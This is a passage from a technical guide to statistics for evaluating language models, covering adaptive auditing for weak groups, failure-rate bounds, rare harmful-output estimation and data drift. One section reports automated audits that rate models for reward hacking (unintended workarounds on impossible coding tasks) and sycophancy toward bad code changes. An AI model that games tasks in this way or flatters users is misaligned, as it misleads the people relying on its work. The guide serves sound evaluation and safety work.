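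Suppose the required accuracy is 90% and the auditor suspects the true accuracy is 70%. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The score starts at 1, and when it reaches 20 the auditor rejects the claim that the model is at least 90% accurate. Three failures and one success give 27 × 0.78 = 21, which is enough to reject it.

If the group's true accuracy is exactly 90%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses on average. If the model's claim is true, no eligible group gives the auditor an expected gain. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can check it after every test and have at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a model whose claim is true.

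The guarantee holds for any group the auditor chooses, but not if the auditor chooses individual inputs. Even a model with 95% accuracy fails on some inputs, and an auditor who could pick them individually would win every bet. Cases an expert has written to break the model can suggest which groups to bet on, but can't count as bets themselves.

With the bet above, the auditor needs about 20 tests on average to win if the group's true accuracy is 70%, and about 160 if it is 80%. At 85%, the group is still a failure mode, but the score tends to shrink. Zhou and colleagues therefore adjust the suspected accuracy using earlier results.

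An auditor can also allow for the time it takes to find a weak group by dividing the initial stake among bets that start at different times. If the whole stake were bet from the first test, thirty successes in a row would reduce the score to about 0.0005. If the auditor then found a group with 70% accuracy, the score would need roughly 69 more tests to reach 20. If the auditor instead saves a fiftieth of the stake for a bet starting at the thirty-first test, that part has to grow a thousandfold to reach 20, which takes about 45 tests.

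*CELEUS* (2026) uses the same kind of score to estimate a model's average risk, with an interval that stays valid as results come in. An adaptive audit doesn't estimate this average, because it tests groups on which the model does poorly far more often than they occur.

### Two experiments

Zhou and colleagues first simulated a model's results on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They assigned each kind of question a probability of a correct answer, making the model weak in chemistry. The required accuracy was 85%, the minimum group size was 5%, and each audit could use up to 250 labels. The adaptive auditor saw only the questions' embeddings, not their subjects. After each label, it retrained a small predictor of accuracy and usually bet on the questions with the lowest predicted accuracy.

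This method detected the weakness far more often than auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance. The best version used both refinements, the adapting accuracy and the divided stake. An auditor who already knew the weak group needed only 15 to 25 labels, which shows how many labels an expert's knowledge can save.

Chemistry makes up 42% of the questions, so it was a much easier target than a group near the 5% minimum. In the most severe simulation, accuracy in chemistry was at most 40%. Then accuracy on the whole set can't exceed 75%, so even the full set of questions counts as a failure mode.

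The second experiment used real results from a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. People had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 results. The system agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% in individual categories. Eleven categories fell below the required accuracy of 83%. The adaptive auditor learned from the text to concentrate on these, and it sampled less accurate categories more often (a rank correlation of −0.84). Again, only an auditor with prior knowledge of the weak categories was faster.

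Both experiments used automated auditors. Zhou and colleagues leave open how well the method works when people direct the search.

### When a model can pass

An auditor who has found nothing after 30 tests might find a failure on the next one. To decide when a model has passed, Zhou and colleagues test a second claim. The auditor claims that they will find a failure mode within a stated budget of tests, and that every group they test after that will also be one. If this claim is rejected, the model has passed this particular audit.

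No method can usefully declare that a model passes before the audit budget is spent, because until then an auditor who is about to find a failure and one who never will can produce exactly the same results. Zhou and colleagues prove that any procedure with at most a 5% chance of a false pass also has at most a 5% chance of correctly declaring a pass early.

Once the budget runs out, the bets switch to the model exceeding the required accuracy. If the required accuracy is 90%, a bet that the true accuracy is 97% multiplies the score by 1.08 for each success and by 0.3 for each failure. Reaching a score of 20 takes 40 successes in a row, and each failure adds about 16 to the number of successes needed. If the budget is 40 tests, these bets start with the fortieth test, so the earliest possible pass comes at test 79, whereas the same model could have failed after three tests.

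A pass means only that this auditor did not do what they claimed. In the simulation, auditors who sampled evenly across known subjects, or who relied on a predictor trained in advance, often passed models that had a failure mode. The test was correct each time because those auditors had failed to find it, but a reader who took the pass as evidence that the model was sound would have been wrong.

A pass would show that the model is sound if the auditor were certain to find any failure mode eventually and had a large enough budget. Searches that keep exploring can meet the first condition in theory, but no finite budget is guaranteed to be large enough. An audit report should therefore describe the auditor's method and budget alongside the result. Running the same auditor on a model with a known weakness and reporting how often it finds that weakness would also help.

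### Minimum sizes and generated prompts

A failure mode must make up a minimum share of the reference distribution, so changing that distribution can change what counts as a failure mode even if the model stays the same. In the clinical experiment, each category makes up 3.6% of the results and the minimum is 5%, so no single category could count as a failure mode, though two weak ones together could. A category with twice that share at another hospital would be large enough by itself.

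When setting the minimum group size for the search, an evaluator can allow for a group's share being larger in deployed traffic than in reference traffic. If a group has to be 5% of deployed traffic to matter, and any group's share can double within the shift set, the search should cover groups that make up at least 2.5% of reference traffic.

Generated prompts are less closely tied to the reference distribution. A bet is valid only if the generator produces prompts from the chosen group in the proportions in which users send them, and someone knows that the group is large enough. Zhou and colleagues consider the second condition plausible for an auditor who knows the field, but the first depends on how good the generator is. If such an audit finds a failure, the model does badly on some group, but that group may be smaller than the minimum. If it finds no failure, that result applies to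 the generator's distribution of prompts, which may differ from that of users.

### Automated auditors depend on their context

Many evaluators now use language models to run the whole search. In Petri, an auditor model writes a scenario, the user's messages and the tools' outputs, and a judge model rates how strongly the target model showed the behaviour being tested, on a scale from 1 to 10.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much the ratings depend on the material given to the auditor. In one condition the auditor could consult a real codebase for inspiration. In another it could read the abstract of a related benchmark and records of the target model's behaviour on it. The table gives average ratings for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Nearly every average is based on 20 audits.

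| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same target, Grok 4.5, scored anywhere from 1.3 to 9.1. Auditors who received only the abstract, without any records, got nearly the same ratings as those in the last column, so most of the increase in that column came from the abstract. With a different description of reward hacking, the records had no effect, but a collection of codebases still lowered the ratings in three of the four pairs. Slater and colleagues don't know whether a codebase limits the range of scenarios the auditor comes up with or whether models cheat less in realistic settings. If the second explanation is right, the lower ratings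 would be closer to what users will experience.

Comparisons between models can also change with the material the auditor is given. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and had no extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 5.7 for sycophancy (supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user) and Grok 4.5 scored 3.4. When the auditor had the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0, although the second gap is small enough to be due to chance.

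Slater and colleagues advise running a pilot with several auditor models before relying on any rating. If the pilot ratings vary as much as those in the table, an evaluator shouldn't treat the average rating as a property of the model. The evaluator can still use the failures that the auditors found, after confirming them by hand.

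## How many prompts are needed, and failures too rare to sample

An evaluator needs a random sample to claim that a model's failures are rare, and rarer failures require a larger sample.

### When every prompt passes

For a failure rate near 10%, about 860 random prompts give a 95% margin of error of two percentage points either way. The usual formula for that margin, $1.96\sqrt{f(1-f)/n}$, gives zero when no prompt fails, so a clean sample needs different arithmetic. If the model fails on a fraction $f$ of inputs, $n$ random prompts all pass with probability $(1-f)^n$. This drops to 5% when

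$$f \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} ,$$

so a clean sample of $n$ prompts bounds the failure rate at about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided they had operated on more than 30 patients.

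Supporting the claim that a model fails on at most one input in 10,000 takes 30,000 prompts without a failure. The model has to be considerably better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. If it fails on one input in 30,000, it will get through all 30,000 prompts without a failure only 37% of the time. If it fails on one in 100,000, it will do so only 74% of the time.

An evaluator who expects an occasional failure can plan a larger test. With one failure the bound is about $4.7/n$, so 47,400 prompts with at most one failure support the same claim. The evaluator has to choose this plan before testing, because planning for 30,000 prompts and extending to 47,400 if one failure appears raises the chance of passing a model that fails on one input in 10,000 from 5% to 7.6%.

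The rule also assumes correct grades and independent tests. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound to $6/n$. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that independence is reasonable when software resets between requests, but not in long conversations or agent tasks, where earlier steps affect later ones. For example, 30,000 replies from 3,000 conversations could provide only as much information as 3,000 independent tests.

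The 30,000 clean prompts include about 3,000 from the worst tenth of traffic, which bounds the failure rate there at one in 1,000. The evaluator doesn't need to know which tenth is worst, because no tenth can have a failure rate more than ten times the overall rate.

### When the test mix differs from deployment

Suppose the evaluator tests $n_k$ prompts from stratum $k$ and they all pass. The probability of this result is

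$$\prod_k (1-f_k)^{n_k} \le e^{-\sum_k n_k f_k} .$$

If $\sum_k n_k f_k$ were greater than 3, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the sum is at most 3, and the deployed failure rate is then

$$F(q) = \sum_k \frac{q_k}{n_k}\, n_k f_k \;\le\; \max_k \frac{q_k}{n_k} \sum_k n_k f_k \;\le\; 3 \max_k \frac{q_k}{n_k} .$$

In words, the rate is at most three times the largest ratio of a stratum's deployment share to its number of tests. Suppose an improved version of the support assistant passes 2,400 billing prompts and 600 technical ones. If deployment is also 80% billing and 20% technical, both ratios are 1/3,000 and the bound is 0.1%. If the technical share rises to 40%, its ratio becomes 0.4/600 and the bound doubles to 0.2%, because all the undetected failures could be in technical requests.

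Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) derived this bound for the computer systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency (*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). At Sizewell B, a British power station, testers ran such a system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 emergencies.

In their numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes of emergency, with only six tests in the rarest class. If emergencies occur in the tested proportions, the bound is 0.1%. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% of emergencies to 10.2%, the formula gives 5.1%, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%. Adding 300 tests in that class reduces the bound to 0.23%, even if a different class grows by ten points instead. Adding 300 tests in every class keeps the bound at 0.1%.

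Dividing 3 by the effective sample size instead would give the wrong bound. For the changed mix in this example, the effective sample size is about 500, so the result would be 0.6%, while the correct bound is 4.0%. Bishop and Povyakalo criticise an earlier formula by Ehrenberger that amounts to the same calculation. (They report its result as 0.2%, apparently because they left out the factor of 3.) Both results are too low because undetected failures may all be in the stratum with the fewest tests.

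### Dividing clean tests among several possible mixes

When several mixes are possible, let $u_k$ be the largest share that stratum $k$ has in any of them. The worst bound over all the mixes is $3\max_k u_k/n_k$. To keep it below a target $b$, every stratum needs at least $3u_k/b$ tests, so the smallest sufficient total is

$$N = \frac{3}{b}\sum_k u_k ,$$

and the best allocation is proportional to $u_k$. This is the same rule that keeps the largest importance weight as small as possible, and unlike the minimax allocation for averages, it ignores how much grades vary.

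If the support assistant may face either an 80/20 or a 60/40 mix of billing and technical requests, the largest shares are 80% for billing and 40% for technical, which add up to 120%. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 then takes 24,000 billing prompts and 12,000 technical ones, or 36,000 in total, only 20% more than for a single known mix. If either type could make up all of the traffic, each would need 30,000 prompts.

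Bishop and Povyakalo give the version of this rule in which every stratum has the same upper limit on its share of traffic. If each of ten strata could make up as much as 30% of traffic, supporting the claim requires 9,000 tests per stratum, or 90,000 overall.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, looked for a "fair" test profile, a way of distributing tests that makes the reliability bound insensitive to later changes in use. His theory assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. If testers run each branch of a program in proportion to the amount of code in it, a later change in use raises the expected risk in some branches and lowers it by the same amount in others. For example, if a program has two branches of equal length and testers split the tests evenly between them, the bound stays the same even if one branch later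 gets 99% of the use. If 99% of the tests go to one branch and use is then evenly split, the bound rises 17-fold.

Bishop concluded that real programs are unlikely to achieve a perfectly fair profile, because they contain loops, shared subroutines and decisions that depend on one another. A language model has no line count from which to predict the number of faults in each stratum, so an evaluator has to use the worst-case bound, which changes with the mix of traffic. With two equally tested strata, the bound doubles if all traffic moves to one of them.

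### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes ten million samples. Deployment simulation has the same limit. To estimate such rates with fewer samples, an evaluator has to use some knowledge of how the failures arise.

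A model could have a failure rate of one in 10,000 because one prompt in 10,000 always makes it fail, or because it fails on every prompt once in 10,000 answers. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 random prompts and generates 30 answers to each. If every prompt has the same small failure rate, the 30,000 answers have a 95% chance of including a failure. If only one prompt in 10,000 causes failures, the chance is under 10%, because the sample probably doesn't contain such a prompt. However many answers the evaluator generates, $m$ random prompts can't rule out a kind of prompt that makes up $3/m$ of traffic and always causes a failure. The rule of three holds in both cases only when each answer comes from a newly drawn prompt.

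Kim and colleagues studied rare inputs by varying the names and numbers in templates for school mathematics problems. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, occurred when one fraction was 2/7. They learned which values caused failures, sampled those values more often, and used importance weights to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, uniform sampling would have needed 156 times as many model runs. They could compute the weights because they had defined the distribution of inputs themselves, but nobody knows the exact probability of a user's prompt.

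Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used importance sampling over inputs for small models that always pick the most likely next token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that for the rarest targets this kind of search often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. That zero is weaker evidence than a random sample with no failures, because the $3/n$ bound doesn't apply to it.

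Models that seem safe can still give rare harmful responses to many requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B generated only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

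### Forecasting the most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict how likely the worst query in a large deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. Their method uses each evaluation query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour. These probabilities are informative even when every answer in the evaluation was harmless, because some queries were more likely than others to produce the behaviour.

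The method converts each probability to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share of queries $S(\psi)$ that score above $\psi$ eventually falls along a straight line on a log scale:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b .$$

The evaluator fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. In a deployment of $n$ queries, the forecast for the highest score is the point where $S(\psi) = 1/n$, so

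$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}} .$$

(In the paper's version, $b$ has the wrong sign.)

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in queries therefore shrinks the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. Extending the fitted line applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase. The forecast is then $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

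In the main experiment, a language model wrote queries designed to elicit information about 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability of a model producing one specific harmful sentence in response to any of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, so the largest extrapolation covered almost three orders of magnitude. They tested two Claude models that are now old, along with their base versions.

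The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error on a log scale was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 evaluation queries to about 20 with 1,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries.

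The method did better in a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, but with only 100 to 500 answers per query, the test could measure only fairly high probabilities.

A behaviour that is rare on every query can also become likely to appear at least once across many queries. If answer $i$ shows the behaviour with probability $p_i$, the chance that at least one of $n$ answers shows it is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$. For a million queries that each have a probability of one in a million, this chance is 63%. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast it for up to 500,000, with an average error of about a factor of 20.

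All these forecasts assume that deployed queries come from the same distribution as the evaluated ones. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the mix, so their results don't show how accurate the forecasts are when users change. An evaluator could fit a separate line for each stratum and forecast the worst of $q_k n$ queries in each, but every stratum would need its own evaluation set of several hundred queries.

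Even if the mix of queries doesn't change, a forecast can miss a rare kind. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the fitted line describes only the kinds of task in the evaluation. Suppose one query in 20,000 is of an especially dangerous kind. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 5% chance of including one, whereas a deployment of 100,000 has a 99% chance. The paper also found that the highest deployed scores on natural prompts were above the line, so the forecast was too low.

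### Importance sampling of outputs

To measure a small elicitation probability, an evaluator can sample answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, and then correct for the alteration. If $P(y)$ is the original model's probability of writing answer $y$, $Q(y)$ is the altered copy's, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $N$ answers is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(y_i)\,\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)} .$$

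Suppose the altered copy fails on 50 of 500 answers, and each of these answers was 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. An evaluator who sampled 500 answers from the original model would probably have seen no failures.

Angell and colleagues made their altered copies by adjusting the model's internal activations during generation so that it refused less often. They report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally matching ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. At a rate of one in 10,000, that yields about one failure per request, which is too few to check the rarest estimates closely.

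They also had a language model reword each request in 25 ways that weren't meant to get around the safety training. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. An estimate for one wording therefore can't be used as the estimate for a whole topic.

A very low estimate may also mean that the altered copy fails in different ways from the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) found this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* when they measured how often a model trained to write secure code still wrote insecure code. When the code could be insecure in several ways, the altered copy seldom produced some of them. The importance sampling estimate was about 1% of the true rate in one case and 11 times the true rate in another.

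Their own method instead measures how quickly the failure rate falls as the alteration is reduced, and extends that trend back to the original model. With about 1,000 graded answers each, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of rates from much larger direct samples. The worst errors were about five times too high and eight times too low. All the tests used versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B. Both estimates can come from the same graded answers, so an evaluator can compare them and treat a large disagreement as a warning.

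Long answers make the weights unstable, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the altered copy gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% lower than the original, the answer has a weight of about 38,000, and one such failure can dominate the estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered copy to fail more often while keeping the weights stable. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, though only for models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and events whose true probability they could verify. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

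### Estimating the tail from answers alone

Outside evaluators seldom have the token probabilities or internal activations that these methods require. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that uses only prompts and answers. RareTrap needs a severity score instead of a pass/fail grade because it approaches a rare failure in steps.

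In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes an answer of at least 6,000 tokens. They ran 1,000 prompts and kept the 10% with the longest answers, all at least 492 tokens. They then varied those prompts, keeping only variants whose answers were also at least that long, until they had 1,000 again. Repeating this process raised the threshold to 1,022 tokens and then 2,243. In the final set, 23.3% of answers reached 6,000 tokens. Each of the three steps kept 10%, so the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 2.3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 runs. Direct sampling with the same number of runs would have produced about one such answer.

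In four comparisons, the estimates were consistent with direct sampling, but Eshra and colleagues do not claim they are accurate for events much rarer than those compared. The prompts were also very unlike real requests. Eshra and colleagues generated them by picking random points in another model's numerical representation of tokens and converting these points to text, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Using a different model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their figures do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment.

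## How old the data may be, and when to renew the set

The calculations so far have treated all labelled prompts as one sample from one period. In practice, labels accumulate week by week, and an evaluator has to decide how many weeks to include. Older labels make the sample larger, but they describe earlier inputs and sometimes an earlier model.

### Precision against age

Suppose a company labels 200 random outputs of its assistant every week. About 10% now fail, and the failure rate has been rising by 0.3 percentage points a week. The average failure rate over the last $k$ weeks has a standard error of about $2.12/\sqrt{k}$ points. The labels are $(k-1)/2$ weeks old on average, so this average is $0.3(k-1)/2$ points below the current rate.

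| Weeks used | Standard error | Average drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 26 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

A window of three or four weeks is best here. In general, if one week's labels have a standard error of $s$ and the rate drifts by $\Delta$ a week, the sum of sampling error and drift error is lowest with a window of about $k = (s/\Delta)^{2/3}$ weeks. If drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long.

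The 26-week average is the most misleading. It would be about 6.3%, with an ordinary 95% margin of less than a point, when the true rate is 10%. Ordinary confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for drift, either during the window or after the last label. If the same drift continues and the result has to hold for eight more weeks, the evaluator should add another 2.4 points, whichever window they use.

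Reweighting can remove some of the drift. If the assistant fails on 5% of billing requests and 20% of technical ones, a rise of 0.3 points a week in the overall failure rate could be due entirely to technical requests' share of traffic growing by two points a week at the expense of billing. The evaluator can then keep the old labels and reweight them to the current mix. The evaluator needs a short window only where the failure rates within strata are changing.

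### Choosing a window when the drift rate is unknown

The drift rate is hard to measure. A trend line through eight weeks of these labels has a standard error of 0.33 points a week, larger than the drift. With 26 weeks the standard error falls to 0.06, but the line is useful only if the drift was steady for half a year.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, avoid estimating the drift rate by comparing windows of different lengths. The evaluator:

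1. computes the failure rate $a_k$ over the last $k$ weeks, for every possible $k$, and a margin $m_k$ for its sampling error;
2. compares each $a_k$ with the rate in every shorter window, and subtracts both margins from the difference;
3. records the largest remainder as $b_k$, the drift that sampling error can't explain, or zero if no remainder is positive;
4. picks the window with the smallest $m_k + b_k$.

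For pass/fail grades, with $n_k$ labels in the window and a sample standard deviation of $v_k$, the two quantities are

$$m_k = v_k\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n_k}} + \frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n_k-1)}, \qquad b_k = \max_{i \le k}\, \max\big(|a_k - a_i| - m_k - m_i,\; 0\big),$$

where $\delta$ sets how cautious the margins are. Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen window's error is at most a modest multiple of the best achievable sum of drift and sampling error. The evaluator doesn't need to know how fast or in what pattern the rate has changed.

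Suppose the assistant's failure rate jumped from 8% to 20% four weeks ago, and the weekly results match these rates exactly. In their experiments, Han and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.1 and drop the second term of the margin. With those settings and 200 labels a week, the method gives:

| Weeks used | Failure rate | Margin | Unexplained drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
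| 4 | 20.0% | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 14.9% | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 14.0% | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 26 | 9.8% | 1.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

The method picks seven weeks and reports 14.9%, which is five points too low, because it can't distinguish the effect of three outdated weeks from chance. With ten times as many labels, it would pick only the four current weeks. With the wider margins that the proof requires for 95% confidence, it would use all 26 weeks and report 9.8%. That result is within the guarantee, which is loose for samples this small.

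Slow drift is even harder to detect. In the first example, where the rate rises by 0.3 points a week, the experimental settings would select about 25 of the 26 weeks. An evaluator with a few hundred labels a week should therefore also use the product's change log, and drop labels that predate any release that could have affected the results.

The adaptive method did well on the real data that Han and colleagues tried, though none of it involved language models. They used it to choose among prediction models trained on different stretches of history. The best fixed window for comparing the models was 64 weeks when forecasting the share of machine-learning papers about deep learning, and four months when predicting apartment prices in Dubai. The adaptive method came close to the best fixed window on the prices and was somewhat worse on the papers, but it clearly beat the worst fixed window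 on both.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) use a simpler search in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. It starts with the most recent observation and keeps doubling the window as long as the results for the longer and shorter windows differ by no more than a threshold based on sampling error. They prove that the error is within a constant factor of the best trade-off between sampling error and drift. For learning a classifier, they also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The threshold does not depend on how much the grades vary, so it is wider than necessary when failures are rare.

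Both guarantees assume independent observations, which fails if one user sends the same template fifty times. Neither limits how much the data may drift, but the guaranteed error is small only if the recent past resembles the present. Requests can also be seasonal, so last April's may be a better guide to this April than those from February. Han and colleagues leave the use of such patterns to future work.

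The guarantees also cover only the period up to the last observation. If a vendor replaces the model the next day and the failure rate doubles, the data already collected will not reflect the change, so no rule for choosing a window can protect against it.

### Evaluation as forecasting

An evaluator usually wants to know how a model will do next month, which is a forecasting problem. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested how well a model's earlier scores predict its score in the next year or month. They ran 19 models (13 open models, plus "thinking" versions of six of them) on 12 datasets of dated material such as patents, court cases and software vulnerabilities. They did the same test with published results for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems sorted by release month.

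The table gives the average error in percentage points. Exponential smoothing is a running average that gives older periods less weight, and Chronos-2 is a neural network trained to forecast many kinds of time series.

| Forecast | 12 datasets, by year | 12 datasets, by month | LiveCodeBench, by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest period only | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
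| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Using only the latest period reduced the error by about a third with yearly periods, a fifth with monthly periods, and 45% on LiveCodeBench. The error still fell by 39% when Thomas and colleagues used only coding problems newer than each model's training data. This restriction excluded older problems that models may have seen in training, since prior exposure would make old scores misleading for a different reason.

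On the monthly data, smoothing achieved nearly all of the improvement that Chronos-2 did, and a spreadsheet can compute it. If $y_t$ is this period's failure rate, the smoothed rate is

$$s_t = a\,y_t + (1-a)\,s_{t-1} .$$

In the example with 200 labels a week, a weight $a$ of 0.4 gives the same standard error and the same average age as a four-week window, so the two errors again add up to 1.5 points.

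Using only the latest period works well partly because the datasets are large. Several had 10,000 examples a year, which gives a yearly score a standard error of about half a point. A company with 200 labels a week has a standard error of 2.1 points, so it gains more from averaging over several periods. The datasets also consist of dated documents rather than user requests, but Seegmiller and Preum found larger losses over longer time gaps with chat prompts too.

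Better forecasts also improved the choice of model. On a task of sorting research papers by subject, choosing by the average of all earlier years selected Llama-3.1-70B in each of 11 years, although the thinking version of Qwen3-32B was best in 10 of them. Across all the yearly data, methods that took dates into account roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

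With monthly scores, however, choosing the model with the best latest score worked worse than choosing the one with the best average over all earlier months, even though the latest score was the better forecast. Chronos-2 improved both the forecasts and the choices. Most of the latest score's forecasting advantage came from tracking changes that affected all the models equally, which don't change their ranking. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore choose the window based on the difference between their results on the same prompts, as Han and colleagues do.

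Newer inputs can be harder or easier, depending on the task. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On more recent material, both were worse at predicting which papers a passage cites but better at answering questions about the news. An evaluator therefore can't correct an old score by subtracting a fixed amount for each year of the data's age.

### A fixed part and a recent part

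Tracking change and describing current use need different samples. The same problem arises in repeated surveys, where García-Luengo and Oña-Casado (2011) recommend keeping the same sample to measure change and drawing a new one each time to estimate a total over several occasions. Replacing part of the sample each time is a compromise.

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 prompts before and after a model update, with a failure rate near 10%. If the two runs use different prompts, the standard error of the change is 3.0 percentage points. If they use the same prompts and the results have a correlation of 0.7, it is 1.6 points. Keeping part of the set fixed therefore helps the evaluator measure the effect of an update, but the evaluator can't use that part to detect that users have started asking for something else.

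The evaluator should also count how many individual results changed, because improvements and regressions can cancel out in the average. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the same requests on each version and tracking the share for which the new version chooses a different kind of outcome, such as answering the request or referring it to a person. If 12 requests in 200 move from answers to referrals and 12 move the other way, the referral rate is unchanged but this share is 12%, and someone can read those 24 cases. The measure doesn't detect changes in the content of an answer, so the evaluator still has to grade the answers.

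The recent part comes from a random sample of current traffic. In the example with 200 labels a week, it could hold the last four weeks of labels, with each new batch replacing the oldest. The evaluator should archive old batches with their dates so they can be used later to rehearse drift. The fixed part also needs replacing eventually, because developers tune models against it and some of its answers go out of date. Running the old and new versions side by side once lets the evaluator link the two series of results.

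Graders change too. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. When a stricter reviewer joined, the average score stopped rising, although the agent was still improving. They could separate the reviewer's effect from the agent's improvement only because another reviewer had scored every batch. The equivalent check for an AI judge is to have it regularly regrade a fixed set of human-graded outputs, called anchors. According to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), regrading 20 essays was enough to catch four of five changes between judge versions.

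When the judge changes, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends adjusting the scores if only their general level has moved, regrading old outputs if their order has changed, and not using the new judge if it can no longer tell good outputs from bad.

### How often to renew

Zhang and Esposito also give a formula for the time between evaluations. Suppose a batch of labels costs $c$, random drift adds $q$ to the variance of the estimate each week, and each unit of variance costs the company $\kappa$ a week in bad decisions. With an evaluation every $h$ weeks, drift adds $qh/2$ to the variance on average, so the weekly cost is about $c/h + \kappa q h/2$. This is lowest at

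$$h = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}} .$$

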